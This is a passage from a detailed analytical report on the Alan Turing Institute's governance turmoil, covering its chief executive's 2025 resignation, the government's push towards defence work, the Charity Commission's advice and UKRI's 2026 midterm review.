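Her explanation is plausible but may be incomplete. The institute had finished reviewing its research and expected to complete the restructuring of its operational teams that autumn. A chief executive hired to reorganise an institution might well leave once the job is nearly done. But less than eight weeks before she resigned, a minister had asked for an executive team with a different background. The board also seems to have begun looking for a successor only around the time of the announcement, which suggests that nobody had planned the departure far ahead. Neither Innes nor Gurr said whether the trustees had asked her to go. The Guardian's *Head of UK’s beleaguered Alan Turing Institute resigns* (2025) reported that she was leaving after a staff revolt and government calls for change. Both did come before her resignation, but that does not show how much either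 contributed to it.

Gurr thanked Innes for a "major contribution" and credited her time in charge with £100 million in core funding, a more focused approach to research and the restructuring. The board wanted the next chief executive to work more closely with defence and security partners, choose specific areas of research and bring in more expertise, including on the board, according to Electronic Specifier's *CEO of Alan Turing Institute steps down amid strategic shift*. These aims were much closer to what Kyle had asked for than the reply of 15 August was.

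After the resignation, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which Kyle led, repeated that the institute had to deliver value for money and said it would keep working towards that. The complainants called the resignation a "first step" and told the BBC that an overhaul of "board and executive alike" should follow. They said the new leaders had to command the confidence of staff, government and regulators, with "the rest of our £100m public funding still at stake".

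### The argument over defence

The government argued that AI was critical to national security and that an institute so reliant on public money should accept "some kind of input" from ministers. DSIT also claimed that the changes would put the institute "where the British public expects it to be", but did not explain the basis for this claim. The institute's own record gave the government a better argument. Chalmers had found that people in the field respected the defence programme more than the rest of the Turing, and the institute itself had argued in 2023 that the UK needed a sovereign capability in defence AI. But neither point explains why the institute should shift its other research towards defence.

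Louis Mosley, the head of Palantir UK, told the BBC that the country was in "an AI arms race against our adversaries" and that the shift was a good idea. Palantir supplies data software to the UK's armed forces, so it had a commercial interest in military spending on AI.

The Centre for British Progress, a think tank, wanted more drastic change than Kyle did. Within weeks of the letter, it published a report calling for the institute to be "dismantled and rebuilt from the ground up", according to UKTN. Kyle had concentrated on the executives, but the think tank wanted to replace the whole board of trustees, giving priority to people from AI, defence and start-ups, and to appoint a chief executive with defence experience. It argued that the institute had fallen behind the frontier of AI research by spreading itself across health, the environment and ethics while ignoring defence. Innes had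 herself said that the Turing worked on too many things, but the claim about defence was wrong, since defence was one of the institute's three grand challenges and a growing source of its income.

Timothy Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who co-chairs a cross-party group on AI in parliament, objected mainly to the government's motives. He said a defence focus was not "inherently problematic", but ministers should not use it as "cover for broader institutional failure". This is a strong objection, because changing the subject of the research would not fix the weaknesses that reviewers had found in governance and financial records, which would matter just as much in a defence institute.

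Clement-Jones also told Times Higher Education that making defence "virtually the exclusive domain" of the Turing would be "a perversion" of its original mission, and that the country needed a body to give dispassionate advice on the ethical use of AI. Kyle had not asked for quite that much in his letter. The institute had already been moving away from ethics before he wrote, since Turing 2.0 left ethics out of the grand challenges. Restoring the advisory role that Clement-Jones wanted would therefore have meant changing the trustees' strategy as well as resisting the minister.

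Harin Sellahewa, professor of computing at the University of Buckingham, was more concerned about the institute's standing. He doubted that it could make a lasting difference to the world's most urgent problems if it worked only on defence and a few projects in health and the environment. He added in Times Higher Education that the narrower focus could exclude many researchers, and that people might stop seeing the Turing as the national institute for AI. Losing that status would be awkward for the institute, which had just changed its constitution and built a wider university network to become more national. But Sellahewa's objections would apply to almost any narrowing, including the one that EPSRC's panel had endorsed. A focus on health alone, for example, would also have excluded most AI researchers.

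The institute's defence work also risked duplicating that of others. Innes and Gurr had promised research that companies and individual universities could not or would not do, but the Ministry of Defence, other UKRI-funded bodies and commercial firms were already working on military AI. When the BBC raised this in October, Gurr accepted that the institute's defence work was "not exclusive" and said it was responding to a request at a time of need, but this did not explain what it could add. The trustees had by then asked Blythe Crawford, a former Royal Air Force commodore, to advise on how the institute could best support the government's plans for AI in defence, national security and intelligence.

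Kyle became business secretary in September's cabinet reshuffle, and Liz Kendall replaced him at DSIT. The policy stayed in place, although the government described it in milder terms. At the end of October a peer asked what ministers were doing to make sure that the institute's new cyber-defence programme did not take money from its other AI research. Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied for the government in November that Kyle had written "proposing a set of changes", and that health and the environment remained grand challenges. In her answer, published by Parallel Parliament, she did not commit to protecting their funding.

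## What regulators and funders concluded after the resignation

### From Innes to Girolami to Williamson

Innes stayed in post for some months after the institute announced her resignation. In October 2025 the institute launched a new science and innovation programme focused heavily on defence, national security and resilience. It said this marked the "conclusion of an internal transformation process" and that the next chief executive would take the programme forward, according to Briefly's *Turing Institute Chief Scientist takes acting CEO role*, a digest of a report in the technology publication The Register. Innes was due to stay until the transformation finished, so she could now leave. The announcement was a little premature, because the institute was still restructuring its operational teams in December.

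Mark Girolami, the chief scientist, then became acting chief executive and was to return to his old job once a permanent successor arrived. He took over between the October announcement and February 2026, when the board named that successor, so Innes probably left around the end of 2025, as planned. Girolami had served on her executive team, in which 93 employees had declared no confidence a year earlier, so his appointment did not give them the new leadership they wanted.

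The board chose George Williamson, the head of His Majesty's Government Communications Centre (HMGCC), whose engineers and scientists build specialist tools for national security. HMGCC confirmed on 11 May 2026 that he had left to join the Turing. Williamson came much closer than Innes to meeting Kyle's demand for executives who knew the sector. But the trustees had themselves said in September that they wanted to work more closely with defence and security partners, so the match does not show that ministers made the choice.

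Williamson, like Innes, came to the Turing from outside academia. If the board had come to see Innes's background as a weakness, it was probably more because she lacked defence experience than because she lacked a university career. Scientific leadership remained separate from the chief executive's job, and in summer 2026 the institute advertised for a "leading AI scientist" to become chief scientific officer. Girolami had been expected to resume his duties as chief scientist, so the institute had either changed its plans or created a different post.

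### Gurr's denial and departure

The Charity Commission's compliance case was still open on 28 October 2025, when the BBC published its interview with Gurr. He denied that the institute had a toxic culture and said an unnamed third party had found no substance in any of the concerns.

It is unclear which investigation he meant. If that investigation covered the allegations in the August complaint, someone must have obtained and investigated them in about eleven weeks. The complainants were anonymous, so an investigator would have struggled to know whom to interview. If he meant only the investigation of the earlier complaint to UKRI, his claim was too broad.

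On 1 April 2026, the institute announced that Gurr had resigned as chair to lead the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, where he had been interim chair since January 2025. Vanessa Lawrence, one of two deputy chairs, became the institute's interim chair. Ministers appoint the CMA's chair, so they evidently did not think events at the Turing disqualified him. By mid-May, both signatories of the August 2025 reply to Kyle had left the institute.

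### The Charity Commission's advice to the trustees

In March 2026 the Charity Commission gave the trustees formal regulatory advice and guidance and closed the case after about six months, without opening a statutory inquiry.

Once the Commission has gathered information in a compliance case, a step described in the Charity Commission's *Regulator critical of former trustees at Coventry City of Culture Trust*, it can close the case with no action or choose from several responses of increasing severity:

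- Formal advice tells trustees what they should do to meet their legal duties. It is not a penalty, but if they ignore it the Commission can take stronger action.
- A regulatory action plan sets out particular improvements that the trustees have to make.
- An official warning is a formal reprimand for a breach of duty or other misconduct.
- A statutory inquiry gives the Commission its strongest powers, including suspending trustees and appointing an interim manager to run the charity.

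Two other Charity Commission cases offer a comparison with the Turing's outcome. In a safeguarding case, the Commission checked what the trustees had done, gave them formal advice and closed the case after further assurances. It said they had avoided further action because of how they responded, and that any repeat would be "a matter of significant concern". The second case involved Sentebale, a charity for children and young people in southern Africa, where several trustees and both founding patrons resigned during a public dispute. The Commission imposed an action plan on the charity. In *Regulator concludes case into Sentebale*, it blamed the charity's weak management mainly on unclear roles and policies, and criticised everyone involved for letting the dispute play out in public.

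The Turing's trustees therefore received one of the milder outcomes. The Commission normally reserves statutory inquiries for serious concerns about misconduct or mismanagement, so its decision suggests that it did not find the most serious allegations proven, or thought the trustees could correct any problems themselves. But it could have closed the case without giving advice, so it evidently thought the trustees needed some. This is hard to reconcile with Gurr's claim that the concerns had no substance, unless the advice dealt with matters his investigator had not examined.

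The complaint mostly concerned events during Innes's tenure, but the Commission addressed its advice to the trustees. It does not settle employment disputes or assess chief executives' performance, so its decision is little evidence of how well Innes did her job. The decision lends some support to the complainants' choice to direct most of their allegations at the board.

### The midterm review of April 2026

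A member of the Lords asked the government how the institute was performing against the terms of its £100 million agreement. Patrick Vallance replied two weeks after the institute announced Innes's resignation. In his answer, published by Parallel Parliament, he said the institute had made progress with its reforms but needed to take further steps away from "a broad portfolio of projects toward a more focused model".

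In April 2026, UKRI's midterm review, *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*, reported "clear evidence of scientific excellence" and praised the institute's people and partnerships. But the reviewers concluded that the institute's strategic alignment, meaning how well its work served national priorities, and its value for money were "not yet satisfactory".

In its statement, UKRI did not mention Innes or give exact dates for the review period. But the review came two years into the five-year grant, and Innes had led the institute for roughly 20 of those 24 months. The verdict therefore covers much of her work, along with that of the trustees, who set the strategy, and of EPSRC, which supervised the grant.

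The finding on value for money could mean that the institute achieved too little for what it spent or that it could not show what it had achieved. UKRI proposed an agreed framework for assessing value, which suggests that measurement was at least part of the problem.

The five recommendations overlap with what EPSRC's quinquennial review had asked for two years before, but they are not the same:

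| UKRI's recommendation, 2026 | Closest request in EPSRC's review, 2024 | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| A single-purpose mission with national resilience, security and defence at its core | Condition: explain what Turing 2.0 would do and achieve | The earlier panel had backed three grand challenges |
| Stronger governance and transparent prioritisation | Conditions: a new constitution, and a plan listing activities to stop or change | The institute had adopted the constitution in February 2024 |
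| The return of external scientific advice and scrutiny | None among the four conditions | The trustees had stood down their advisory board in 2021–22 |
| Stronger engagement with key stakeholders, including on the board | Condition: governance in the interest of the whole UK; recommendation: a partnerships plan | The emphasis had moved from independence towards representation |
| A value-for-money framework agreed with EPSRC | Condition: a five-year financial plan, monitored by EPSRC | The earlier condition was mainly about tracking money |

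The funders had changed their minds about the institute's mission. In March 2024 Kedar Pandya of EPSRC wrote that secure funding would let the institute develop "focused programmes within their three Grand Challenges". Innes said in UKRI's *Review to shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* that the panel's recommendation of five more years' funding gave the institute "a foundation for longer term planning". Two years later, UKRI wanted a single mission. Even if the institute had done everything the first panel asked, it would still have fallen short of this, so it would be unfair to hold Innes responsible for the whole finding on alignment.

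But UKRI also said that the institute still had to "articulate a clear strategic purpose", which is close to what the first panel had wanted by March 2024. That panel had asked EPSRC and DSIT to work with the institute to define, by the same date, what a national institute for AI should do, so all three share the blame for the continuing confusion.

The recommendation on prioritisation concerns Innes most directly, because she and her executives probably chose which projects to close. It gives some independent support to the no-confidence letter's complaint about transparency, but it does not show that she chose the wrong projects.

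The lack of outside scientific advice was mainly the trustees' responsibility. UKRI's call for "reinstating" it implies that the trustees had still not properly replaced the Scientific Advisory Board about four years after standing it down. A panel of outside experts could have questioned the choice of projects, which would have been especially useful to a chief executive who did not come from a research post.

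UKRI's recommendation on stakeholders may be awkward to carry out. The first panel had said that a national institute must be independent and impartial, with a board that protects this. It had also warned that partners bring their own priorities and limitations, and that defence partnerships, for example, could conflict with responsible innovation. UKRI did not specify in its announcement which stakeholders should sit on the board. If they include the defence and security bodies that fund the institute's research, the trustees will have to manage a conflict of interest.

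EPSRC also bears some responsibility for the weak oversight of money. According to EPSRC's published review, the institute had to meet the four conditions, or at least agree a clear timeline for meeting them, before it received further core funding. The panel called carrying out its advice "a shared responsibility" between institute and funder. Innes wrote in her response that the trustees and her executive team were already addressing the conditions, and Pandya wrote that an action plan was in place. The new grant began that spring. Two years later, UKRI still thought EPSRC and the institute needed to agree on how to judge value for money.

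UKRI's five recommendations in 2026 do not cover redundancies, staff welfare or diversity, so they neither support nor contradict what staff had said about these subjects. The first panel had asked for a staff plan that included career paths, and for more diversity among senior and programme leaders. It completed its report on 20 December 2023. The institute appointed four men as science directors the next month, though the people making the appointments may not have seen the report by then.

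### Progress by November 2026

UKRI asked the institute for a plan and a set of "critical success factors" by September 2026. These factors were the results by which others could judge the institute. UKRI would help Williamson and the institute draw up the plan and the factors, and an independent assessment would follow.

On 30 November, Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026) reported that reviewers had found "positive progress" towards better value for taxpayers, and that the institute was on the right trajectory. This was probably the promised assessment, because it came about two months after the plan was due, concerned one of the two areas that UKRI had found unsatisfactory in April, and measured progress, which implies an earlier starting point. However, Times Higher Education called it a "midterm review", the name of the April exercise,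 and did not present it as a check of the September plan.

"Positive progress" is also a weaker verdict than "satisfactory". If the reviewers were measuring change since April, they were mostly judging the work of Williamson and the interim chair, Vanessa Lawrence. But some of the improvement could have come from the closures and reorganisation Innes oversaw, since savings from a restructuring often arrive after the people who planned it have left.

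The institute's progress towards a single mission was less obvious. In October 2026 a job advertisement in the Alan Turing Institute's *Vacancy Search Results* still listed four areas of work: environment, sustainability, defence and national security, and fundamental AI research. Health, one of the three grand challenges Innes inherited, was missing. Recruitment text can lag behind strategy, so this is only weak evidence of the institute's actual work. The post was for a distinguished scientist in "sovereign language modelling", which combined the government's demand for sovereign capabilities with the technology that Chalmers had accused the institute of neglecting.
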